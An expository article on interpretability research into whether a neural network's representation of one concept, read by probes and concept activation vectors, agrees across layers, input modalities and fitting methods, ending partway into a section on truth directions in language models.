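# Abstraction inconsistency in AI models: how representations of one concept can conflict across layers and input modalities

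## What would it mean for a model's concept to contradict itself?

A neural network processes its input in many successive steps, and some networks accept text, images and sound. At any step, and for any kind of input, researchers can try to read out whether the network has registered a given concept, such as "striped" or "true". Abstraction inconsistency occurs when two readings of the same concept, taken at different layers, levels of generality or input modalities of one model, conflict, as they sometimes do. The term is not established. Researchers speak of layer consistency, cross-modal inconsistency or hierarchical consistency, depending on which readings they compare. In all of this work, measurement alone does not settle whether two different readings contradict each other.

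### Reading a concept out of a network

Suppose a model accepts both pictures and text, and someone gives it a photograph of a zebra. The network's first layer takes the photograph as a grid of numbers and computes new numbers from it. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, through perhaps several dozen layers. A layer's depth is its position in this sequence, and the list of numbers it produces for an input is the layer's activation for that input. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and photographs of zebras tend to land in a different region of that space from photographs of horses. The same model can also take the word "zebra" as input. Text, images and audio are different modalities, or forms of input. The word produces its own sequence of activations, which may or may not be close to the photograph's.

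Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. In a simplified version of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use in their survey of research on the internal workings of networks, the total after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ(x) = h₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + u_ℓ(x)

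where x is the input, h₀(x) its first encoding and u_k(x) the update from layer k. Because every layer writes into the same total, activations from layers 10 and 20 have the same number of coordinates, and one can at least compare them. In many image classifiers the layers differ in size, and a direct comparison makes no sense without some translation between them.

To find out whether a layer registers zebras, researchers usually train a probe. The standard recipe, as in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is to collect the layer's activations for many inputs with known labels and to train a second, small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe does well on inputs it has not met before, the activations carry information about the property. A linear probe computes a score, w·h − b, where h is the activation, w a list of weights and b a cut-off, and the reading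 is "zebra" when the score is above zero. The weights w point in some direction in the activation space, and that direction is the concept direction for "zebra" at that layer. (One version of it, common in work on image classifiers, goes by the name of concept activation vector.)

Cosine similarity and AUROC are two measures that come up often. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, u and v. It is u·v divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0. AUROC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives. For example, if two zebra photographs score 5 and 2 on a zebra detector and two horse photographs score 3 and 1, the zebra scores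 higher in three of the four zebra-horse pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

A probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information it detects. To find out, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation and observing the output. For example, they might remove the component along the zebra direction from the photograph's activation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model still names a zebra.

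### Depth, generality, sameness

The word "abstraction" causes trouble of its own, because researchers use it for at least three different things.

Abstraction can mean depth in the network, although later layers are only roughly more abstract than earlier ones. In the standard account, which Räz (2023) repeats in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, a classifier of cats, dogs and cows registers colours and textures in its first layers, eyes, ears and fur in its middle layers, and whole animals in its last layers. In CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to captions, simple perceptual features dominate at every layer, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports only a gradual rise in the share of object-level and abstract features. In language models, the last layers may not be the most abstract. According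 to *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), the middle layers show stronger signs of turning particular words into compact rules that no longer depend on the vocabulary, while the outer layers mostly preserve and route information.

Abstraction can also mean generality. In this sense, "animal" is more abstract than "zebra", regardless of where in the network each is represented. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which studies image models whose predictions pass through named concepts, includes a test that the parent concept "building" should be active whenever "school" is. Both activations can be measured at the same layer.

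Abstraction can also mean that a concept has the same encoding in every context. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) borrow this usage from neuroscience. The difference between the encodings of a square and a circle is abstract to the degree that it points in the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones.

A network could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, its middle layers might encode "zebra" the same way whether the zebra is on grass or snow, yet the network might sometimes represent "zebra" without also representing "animal".

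### When a difference is a conflict

Two readings of "zebra" conflict only if their verdicts are opposite or the model gives different answers. A difference in geometry alone is not a conflict.

A low cosine similarity between a concept's directions at two layers is weak evidence that the layers conflict, and a high one does not rule conflict out. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, and zebra photographs score high on the first coordinate at layer 10 and on the second at layer 20. The concept directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0, as low as one would expect for unrelated concepts. Yet a photograph with activation (3, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 3) at layer 20 is classified as "zebra" at both, because the layers represent the same concept differently. Now suppose both directions are (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1, but the probe at one layer has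 a cut-off of 1 and the probe at the other has a cut-off of 3. A photograph with a first coordinate of 2 at both layers is then classified as "zebra" by the first probe and "no zebra" by the second.

Different answers are easier to recognise. Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether the photograph shows a zebra, but no when asked about a written description of the same scene. If the photograph and the description convey the same thing, something is wrong whatever the activations look like. The verdicts inside the model need not be opposite, however. Every layer might yield the verdict "zebra" for both inputs, and the failure might occur in the last step from activation to word. Two layers might also yield opposite verdicts while the model still answers correctly.

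Opposite readings from two probes are a contradiction only if both probes track the same property. When two probes are trained to detect zebras, the one at an early layer may actually track dense parallel edges, while the one at a late layer tracks the animal. Given a striped deckchair, the early probe reads positive and the late probe reads negative, and each is right about the property it tracks. This can happen even if both probes are trained on the same photographs, because in most collections of photographs nearly everything with dense parallel edges is a zebra.

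### What it takes for an activation to be wrong

If one reading is "zebra" and the other "no zebra", and both concern the same property of the same picture, at least one is false. A conflict therefore requires internal states that can be false, and it is not obvious that activations can be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with an old philosophical idea of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version of that idea, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing something only meant carrying information in this strict sense, no state could misrepresent.

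People often see faces in electrical outlets. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) consider a brain area that responds identically to real faces and to outlets. If all that matters is what the response correlates with, the area correctly represents "a face or something like a face" and has made no mistake. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if the area has a function, such as picking out other people. The paper therefore separates three notions of representation: a state may merely carry information, it may carry useful information in a form that later processing could use, or later processing may actually use it. A successful linear probe supports at most the second, because the state it reads may have no effect on what the system does. A system can also use good information badly. For example, someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the side of an object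 even though the visual system has preserved nearly everything about where the object is.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns such ideas into tests for networks. She proposes that a layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could at least in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

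The information that activations h carry about a label Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy error cannot fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is present. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model uses the information about singular and plural, erasing that and nothing else should move the split towards even. A shift to 99% for "was" would suggest that the erasure damaged some other property.

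Her test of misrepresentation runs in the opposite direction. Suppose that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one layer encodes "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher adjusts that layer's activation until probes classify the word as a noun, keeps the probe readings for other properties fixed, and checks whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all, which matters when comparing layers. An AUROC of 0.5 at an early layer suggests that the probe finds no information about zebras there yet, so there is nothing for other layers to contradict. An AUROC near 0, from a probe that works well elsewhere, does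 suggest a contradiction, because the information is present but reversed.

The test can miss conflicts between layers because it counts an activation as wrong only if correcting it improves the output. Suppose layer 10 encodes the zebra as a horse, but later layers repair the error and the model answers correctly. Correcting layer 10 would then improve the output little or not at all, so the test, applied strictly, would not count layer 10 as wrong. A natural fix would be to judge the correction by its effect on both the final answer and readings at the layers in between.

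*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that representing and misrepresenting explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. Two states that cannot be wrong cannot contradict each other, however one defines representation, so this dispute probably matters less here than it does for the theory of representation.

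### Whose concept is it?

Whether a state is wrong also depends on how one describes the network, and this seems the deeper problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of items, in which the system must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. A sensible procedure checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose a network follows this procedure except on one input, where two unlike items put it into the state it normally enters for identical ones, and it answers wrongly. If we describe the network as following the procedure, it misrepresented that pair. But a second description, which adds the exception to the procedure, fits the network perfectly and implies no error. To speak of misrepresentation, one has to prefer the simpler description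 even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest one might prefer it because simpler descriptions may predict better, or because a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and push the network to correct it.

The striped deckchair presents the same choice. A researcher could say that both layers represent the concept "zebra" and the early layer incorrectly applies it to the deckchair, or that the early layer represents a different concept, "zebra or deckchair", and neither layer makes an error.

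Räz is more sceptical, because the usual methods specify a concept through sets of examples, and examples never fully fix a meaning. Where people see a plane, a network may register a shiny tube with horizontal bars, so it takes a human interpreter to say that the network learned "airplane". This is a version of the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with others that no human uses, and that the evidence for single units storing human concepts is very weak. It also reports the philosopher Florian Boge's proposal that networks have only "functional concept proxies", states that function like a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its ties to other concepts. If Boge is right, a proxy that works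 for photographs and another that works for text would sometimes give opposite answers, but the model would have no single concept that contradicts itself.

Barez and colleagues, who are more comfortable with concept directions, define a concept broadly as a distinct, reusable unit of information, identifiable across contexts, that need not match any human category. Even so, they warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be just one of several internal structures for refusal. Two probes could then be detecting different structures.

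These problems affect claims about layers, but not conflicts between answers, which anyone can observe without interpreting directions. As a partial remedy, Räz suggests combining several methods and using synthetic data, where the experimenter decides what the concepts are.

### Tests for having a concept at all

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) had already built an experiment of that sort in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. Their images fall into 18 classes with invented names, and each class combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, is horizontal, oval and clean. They derived four tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and ran them on five image networks. Three of the networks had earlier been trained on large collections of images, and the other two were trained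 only on the images from this experiment.

The first test checked whether the labels follow the defining visual features, and about 98% were correct. When colour matched the class in 99% of the training images, the three pretrained networks still labelled about 75% of images that broke this link correctly, against a chance rate of 5.6%. The second test checked whether "vertical" is represented the same way across classes. A probe for layout was trained on some classes and tested on others, and its accuracy stayed around 75% even in the hardest version. The third test checked separability by erasing the layout from an activation, and the shape and stroke mostly remained readable.

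The last test checked whether the networks use these concepts. If they do, a network whose layout concept has been erased should no longer be able to tell apart two classes that differ only in layout. In all five networks, however, a classifier that predicted the class label from the altered activation still distinguished layouts far above chance, so it must have used something other than what the layout probe had detected. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "oval" and "horizontal" separately but also store "oval and horizontal" as a unit, and that the label depends on the unit. The result may equally be due to their erasing tool, which removed only the most prominent linear trace of a concept and, when used repeatedly, damaged all the concepts together.

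They also looked at individual layers. The parts became readable at earlier layers than the whole classes, and for most of the networks, the accuracy of the class readings was close to what the accuracy of the part readings would predict. But until the last layer, the two kinds of reading went wrong on different images, with the transformer version of CLIP as a possible exception. So at a given layer, the shape probe may output "rectangle" for an image that the class probe labels "dax", even though a dax is oval by definition. At least one of these outputs must be false, so the readings clearly conflict. There may still be no conflict inside the network. If the layer cannot yet tell rectangles from ovals, both probes are guessing, and their guesses will often differ.

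## Do concept vectors from different layers of an image classifier agree?

Concept vectors from different layers usually agree, at least in the later layers. If the vector from one layer indicates that stripes raise the network's score for "zebra", the vectors from most of the other layers researchers have tested do too. But in a minority of cases, a concept appears to raise a class's score in one layer and lower it in another. It is unclear how many of these reversals come from the network and how many from the way researchers fit the vectors.

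### From example images to a score

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) as a way to test a trained network for concepts that nobody had specified during training. To build a CAV for "striped", a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations of perhaps 50 striped and 50 random images at one chosen layer. If a is an image's activation, the probe learns a vector v and a number b such that, as far as possible,

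a · v + b > 0 for the striped images, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the random images.

The vector v is the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped side.

To find out whether the network uses the concept, testing with CAVs, or TCAV, adds a very small intervention. Let s(a) be the score that the remaining layers compute for the class "zebra" from the activation a. The sensitivity of a photograph x to "striped" is the rate at which this score changes as the activation moves along v:

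D(x) = lim (ε → 0) [s(a + εv) − s(a)] / ε = ∇s(a) · v

Here the gradient ∇s(a) lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. A photograph with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers its score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs whose sensitivity is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

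A different set of random images gives a slightly different CAV, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with several random sets and average the TCAV scores, as Wenkmann and Garreau describe in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). Nicolson, Schut and colleagues used 30 random sets in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the most detailed study of how CAVs differ between layers. They also trained CAVs to separate random images from other random images. The average TCAV score of these meaningless vectors is the null score, often very close to 0.5. A concept has a positive influence on the class if its scores are significantly above the null score, and a negative influence if they are significantly below it.

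All of this happens at a single layer, which the researcher has to choose. Nicolson and colleagues discuss a skin cancer study that used CAVs from only one layer. They found that almost no papers in medical imaging and computer vision checked whether the choice of layer affected their results.

### Why an exact match is nearly impossible

Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that an input with activation a at the earlier layer has activation a′ = f(a) at the later one. Let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs for "striped" at these layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the two vectors consistent if

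f(a + v₁) = a′ + v₂ for every input.

In other words, adding the striped vector at the earlier layer and running the network forward to the later layer gives the same result as adding that layer's own striped vector. If so, all subsequent layers receive the same numbers, and the two vectors have the same effect on the output.

Very few functions f allow this. The condition can be rearranged as v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a). Since v₂ must be the same for every input, its derivative with respect to a is zero, so f′(a + v₁) = f′(a). The derivative of f therefore repeats whenever a moves by v₁. Nicolson and colleagues split this repeating derivative into its average, M, and a remainder that averages zero over each repetition. Integrating both parts gives

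f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant and g is a periodic function with g(a + v₁) = g(a). If we put this form back into the condition, g cancels out and v₂ = Mv₁ remains. A purely periodic f would make v₂ zero, and a zero vector has no direction.

A linear f meets the condition, because a constant g counts as periodic. Any other f would need a wave-like component whose period exactly matches the CAV's direction and length. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle approximate such a function, but they think this is unlikely.

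The proof assumes that f is differentiable everywhere, which isn't quite true of networks that contain ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nicolson and colleagues treat ReLU separately and reach the same conclusion. For example, suppose f is just a ReLU and v₁ = (0, 1). An activation of (1, −2) becomes (1, 0) at the later layer. If we add v₁ first, we get (1, −1), which also becomes (1, 0), so the later vector v₂ would have to be (0, 0). But an activation of (1, 2) stays (1, 2), and adding v₁ makes it (1, 3), so v₂ would have to be (0, 1) here, which means that no single v₂ works for both activations.

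Nearly any nonlinear network fails this strict definition, so failing it is poor evidence of a conflict. For example, suppose that these two activations come from the only two photographs of a class, and that the class's score is the second coordinate at the later layer. At the later layer, a step along (0, 1) raises the score for both photographs, so the TCAV score is 1. At the earlier layer, the same step raises the score only for the second photograph, because the ReLU discards the change to the first. The TCAV score there is 0.5, which looks neutral. But random directions also score lower at the earlier layer, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.5 at the later layer. The concept scores above the random average at both layers, so both results indicate that it raises the class's score.

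### How large is the mismatch?

Since an exact match is out of reach, Nicolson and colleagues measured how far the vectors are from one. Their consistency error is the distance between the two results that the definition requires to be equal:

error = ‖f(a + v₁) − (a′ + v₂)‖

They first scaled each vector to about 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer, so that the altered activations would stay close to ones the network normally produces.

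To judge how large the error was, they kept v₁ fixed and tried several substitutes for v₂. They made one by adjusting v₂ step by step until the error stopped falling, to find the lowest error any vector could achieve. Another was f(v₁), the earlier vector passed through the intervening layers as if it were an activation, which would give no error if those layers preserved addition. They also tried vectors with random coordinates and CAVs trained on random images, to see how large the error would be for unrelated directions.

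They ran this comparison for "striped" near the end of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, which had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. Ordinary striped CAVs had a smaller error than the random vectors but a larger one than the optimised vector. The optimised and projected vectors both had errors above zero.

The optimised vector's remaining error probably has little to do with conflict. For a very small step, f is almost linear around each activation a, and the matching later vector is J(a)v₁, where J(a) is the matrix of rates at which the later coordinates change with the earlier ones. In a nonlinear network, J(a) varies between photographs, while v₂ has to be the same for all of them. Much of the remaining error must come from this variation. The comparison with random vectors is more informative and suggests that the CAVs at the two layers are related.

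Nicolson and colleagues speculate that the vectors represent different components of the same concept. To look for these components, they repeatedly altered random noise until the image matched a CAV as strongly as possible. For "car", the images from earlier layers of ResNet-50 contained many box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars. If the earlier vector tracks boxes and the later one tracks car parts, opposite readings for a cardboard box would be no more of a conflict than those for the striped deckchair.

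### When the signs are opposite

A difference in the sign of the influence is stronger evidence. To know the right answer in advance, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images, each containing four objects with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "solid red squares", and a small network learned to classify new images with 99.98% accuracy.

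For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at the network's fourth layer and a negative influence at its fifth. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both layers, so missing shape information does not explain the reversal. The positive result looks like the mistaken one, because crosses are not part of the class and each cross takes up one of only four places for objects in an image, leaving less room for a solid red square.

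Their ResNet-50 example is weaker. At a late layer, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while at earlier layers these classes were not sensitive to it. The classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. A researcher would draw different conclusions depending on the layer, but a positive influence and no detectable influence are not opposites. Perhaps only the later layers connect stripes to particular animals.

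Nicolson and colleagues found a clearer reversal in a ResNet-50 that they had trained further to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Some photographs of skin lesions include a ruler, which a network could wrongly learn to treat as a clue. The TCAV score for "ruler" was above the null score at one layer and below it at a later one. The ruler classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which gave no reason to trust either layer more, and the researchers drew no conclusion about whether rulers influence the diagnosis.

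To find out how common such disagreement is, they introduced the TCAV layer consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the null score − 0.5)|

Suppose a researcher tests five layers. If all five fall on the same side of the null score, the consistency score is 1. With four above and one below, the share is 0.8 and the consistency score is 0.6. With three above and two below, the consistency score is 0.2, the lowest possible for five layers because a score of 0 requires an even split.

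| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of at most 0.5 | 23% | 14% |

These means imply that, for an average pair, about 92% of the layers in Elements and 93% in ResNet-50 have the majority sign. If the signs at eight layers were independent coin flips, the mean consistency score would be about 0.27. But each layer computes its activation from the previous one, so some agreement is expected. The ResNet-50 figures also cover only eight late layers, and agreement could well be lower in earlier layers.

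However, the 96 pairs in ResNet-50 combine each of 16 concepts with each of 6 classes, including "sea" with "academic gown". If a concept has almost no influence on a class, it hardly matters that two layers give it different signs. But the consistency score treats this disagreement the same as one where a concept strongly helps a class at one layer and strongly harms it at another.

### How much depends on fitting the vector?

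Researchers can compute a CAV in several ways. A support vector machine (SVM), the method that TCAV commonly uses, places the boundary according to the examples closest to it. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the other images from the average activation of the concept images. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared the two methods in three image classifiers and a text classifier. For each layer, they calculated its agreement with the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores:

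agreement = average over concepts of (1 − |TCAV score at the layer − TCAV score at the penultimate layer|)

In most cases agreement stayed above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one, and on average it was lower in layers further back. The fitting method often mattered as much as the layer. In a DenseNet-121 image classifier trained to tell blond from non-blond hair, the average SVM score for "necktie" and the class "non-blond" was 1.00 at the penultimate layer, 0.45 one layer earlier and 0.52 two layers earlier. The difference of averages gave 1.00 at all three layers, so researchers using only the SVM might have concluded that the layers disagree about neckties.

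In these results for ResNet-50, the simpler method did not always increase agreement. The ImageNet columns concern the influence of "stripes" on several animal classes.

| Layer, from late to early | Melanoma, averages | Melanoma, SVM | ImageNet, averages | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4.1 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
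| 3.5 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of averages may produce a worse vector for complex classification problems, and they recommend the SVM for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement between layers there. But if researchers choose a method because it makes the layers agree, that agreement is no longer good evidence about the network. A method could also make layers agree by finding the same wrong direction in each one.

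The paper gives the low ImageNet figures less attention than they deserve. An agreement of 0.244 means that the TCAV scores at the two layers differ by 0.756 on average. Two scores between 0 and 1 that differ by more than 0.5 must lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the layers gave opposite results about stripes for at least some animals. Even the SVM must have produced some of these reversals, because its average difference at the earliest layer was 0.557.

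It is less certain that these are reversals of influence, because the agreement score ignores the null score. In the ReLU example above, the two layers would have an agreement of only 0.5 even though the concept helps the class at both. The penultimate layer also exaggerates differences. Only a linear step separates it from the class scores, so the gradient is the same for every photograph, and a single CAV has a TCAV score of exactly 1 or 0. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out of their ImageNet and Elements tests for this reason, although the later layer in their ruler example appears to be one.

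### Noise, or the wrong concept

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said et al., 2026) offers another explanation for opposite scores. TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity and ignores its size. If a concept has no influence on a class, the estimated sensitivity falls slightly above or below zero by chance. More example images make the CAV more precise and bring the estimate closer to zero, but its sign stays just as unpredictable. Two layers could therefore give a neutral concept opposite scores even though nothing in the network conflicts.

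Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. In the version they consider most principled, each photograph contributes Φ(D/τ), where D is its sensitivity, τ is how much D typically varies across redraws of the example images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For example, if D is 0.1τ at one layer and −0.1τ at another, ordinary TCAV counts 1 and 0, while the graded version gives 0.54 and 0.46. If D is 3τ and −3τ, the graded version gives 0.999 and 0.001, and chance is an implausible explanation for the disagreement between the layers.

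Chance probably explains fewer of the reversals that Nicolson and colleagues report, because they averaged over 30 CAVs and tested the results for significance. But all 30 CAVs for a concept used the same concept images and differed only in their random images. If the striped images also happened to share, say, a dark background, that would affect every CAV in the same way and the test would not detect it.

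Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that CAVs pick up much besides their concept. They trained an ordinary CAV for "horse" in ResNet-50 and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second CAV to separate these mistakes from other images without horses. Although its training images contained no horses, the second CAV could still tell images with horses from images without them. Across 148 concepts, CAVs trained this way were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs. The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". The horse vector seems to get much of its accuracy from things that appear with horses, such as grass and hay.

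This may explain why layers disagree. If a CAV mostly tracks grass at one layer and the animal at another, it could have opposite influences on a class, and labelling both vectors "horse" would be misleading. The striped deckchair illustrated the same problem, but here the error rate has been measured. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that adding the "dog" vector raised the scores of ResNet-50's dog breeds in about 70% of cases, but that these classes did not stand out at several late layers. They attribute this to vectors that had missed the concept, since concepts generally become easier to read out linearly in later layers. They did not test that explanation layer by layer.

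Concepts can also become mixed because they occur together in the network's training data. In one version of Elements, Nicolson and colleagues allowed only triangles to be red. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images of striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not relying on colour. Instead, the "red" vector partly represented "triangle". If the proportions of such a mixture change from layer to layer, TCAV scores could change too, even if the network treats red and triangles the same way throughout.

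### Can a better vector restore agreement?

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, suspected that ordinary CAVs are too loosely defined. Many different boundaries often separate two groups of activations almost equally well, so a CAV can rotate considerably before its classifier gets noticeably worse. A concept boundary vector depends more closely on the shape of the gap between the groups. To compute one for two concepts such as "cat" and "automobile", Walker pairs nearby activations from opposite groups, draws an arrow across the gap within each pair, and looks for the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to all the arrows.

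Walker tested these vectors in a vision transformer trained to sort small images into ten classes. Between layers 10 and 11, boundary vectors typically had a lower consistency error than CAVs, but the error was still not zero. Across the network, the errors for the class pairs Walker plots peaked at layers 5 and 6 and then declined. Walker suggests that the middle layers separate finer details of the classes, which later layers only refine.

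The lower error suggests that part of the mismatch between layers comes from how researchers fit CAVs. It is hard to say how much, because Walker's formula omits the factor that kept the steps small in the original experiment. Walker's steps are as long as an average activation, about a hundred times larger in relative terms than those of Nicolson and colleagues, and could produce activations unlike any that normally occur in the network. The error sizes in the two studies are therefore not comparable. A smaller error also does not show that fewer concepts change sign between layers.

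In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain one vector per concept for the whole network. They trained a small network for each layer to compress that layer's CAVs to a common length and decode them again. Another network then brought together the compressed vectors for the same concept at different layers and pushed them away from vectors trained on random images. A final network combined each concept's vectors into one global vector. To compute TCAV scores, they decoded this global vector into a separate vector for each layer to replace that layer's original CAV.

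The scores became much more uniform across layers. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the standard deviation of the scores for "dotted" and the class "zebra" fell from 0.218 to 0.019. For "striped" it fell from 0.185 to 0.042, while the mean score fell from 0.783 to 0.699. The standard deviation also fell for every other combination of concept and class that He and colleagues list, in all three networks they tested.

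This uniformity is not a discovery about the networks, because the method trains for it directly. In the last stage, the training objective is

3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (distance of the decoded vectors from the aligned ones)

The first term penalises any difference between layers, whether it comes from noise, a badly fitted CAV or a real difference in what the layers do. The second term limits how far the vectors can move, but it has only a third of the weight. The image classifier never changes, so its original CAVs still exist and give the original scores.

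So fusion cannot remove a conflict from the network. If the layers differ only because of noise, fusion may be a sensible way to remove the conflict from the measurements, since it combines several noisy estimates of the same thing. But if "cross" really helps a class at one layer and harms it at the next, the fused vector would hide this. He and colleagues present some evidence that the fused vectors still track their concepts. On zebra photographs, for instance, the fused maps of where "striped" is active concentrate on the animal, whereas the original maps also include parts of the sky. But the fused maps combine all the layers, so they cannot show whether the vector for each layer has kept its meaning.

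Scores for concepts that should be irrelevant improved in one model but not in the other. He and colleagues count "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras. In GoogLeNet its mean score fell from 0.647 to 0.503, about neutral, as they had hoped. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, it rose slightly, from 0.618 to 0.628, and stayed above the 0.600 for "striped". The scores for both concepts now varied little across MobileNetV2's layers, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.017, but they implied that zigzags matter at least as much to a zebra as stripes.

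## Why do early and late layers of a language model disagree about truth?

Reversals between layers are clearer in language models than in image classifiers. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones, using only statements without "not", such as "The city of Paris is in France". At an early layer, this probe can rank statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards, while a probe trained the same way at a later layer ranks them correctly. The most likely explanation is that the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together but have not yet combined this with the "not".

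### The hope for a single truth direction

A truth direction is a concept direction along which true statements score higher than false ones. If one direction worked for every topic and type of sentence, researchers could use it to detect when a model outputs a statement that its own activations represent as false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows one way a truth direction can arise in a network that only learns to predict text. Its single-layer network was trained on sequences that each contained two claims, either both true or both random. Representing whether the first claim was true therefore helped the network set its confidence when predicting the second, and a truth direction formed.

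In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for truth directions in Meta's Llama 2 models. Each layer of a language model computes an activation for every token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the final full stop, which can draw on the whole statement. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The directions also affected the output. When Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction from statements about cities to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false Spanish statements, the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved 85% of the way to its level for true statements.

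That direction came from both plain and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained only on plain statements fail on statements with "not". Marks and Tegmark improved the results by adding negated statements to the training data, but it remained unclear why a single word would make a truth direction fail.

### A probe at every layer

Previous studies had usually examined one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer. They used four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. Their nine tasks require different amounts of work to tell true from false:

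| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
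| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
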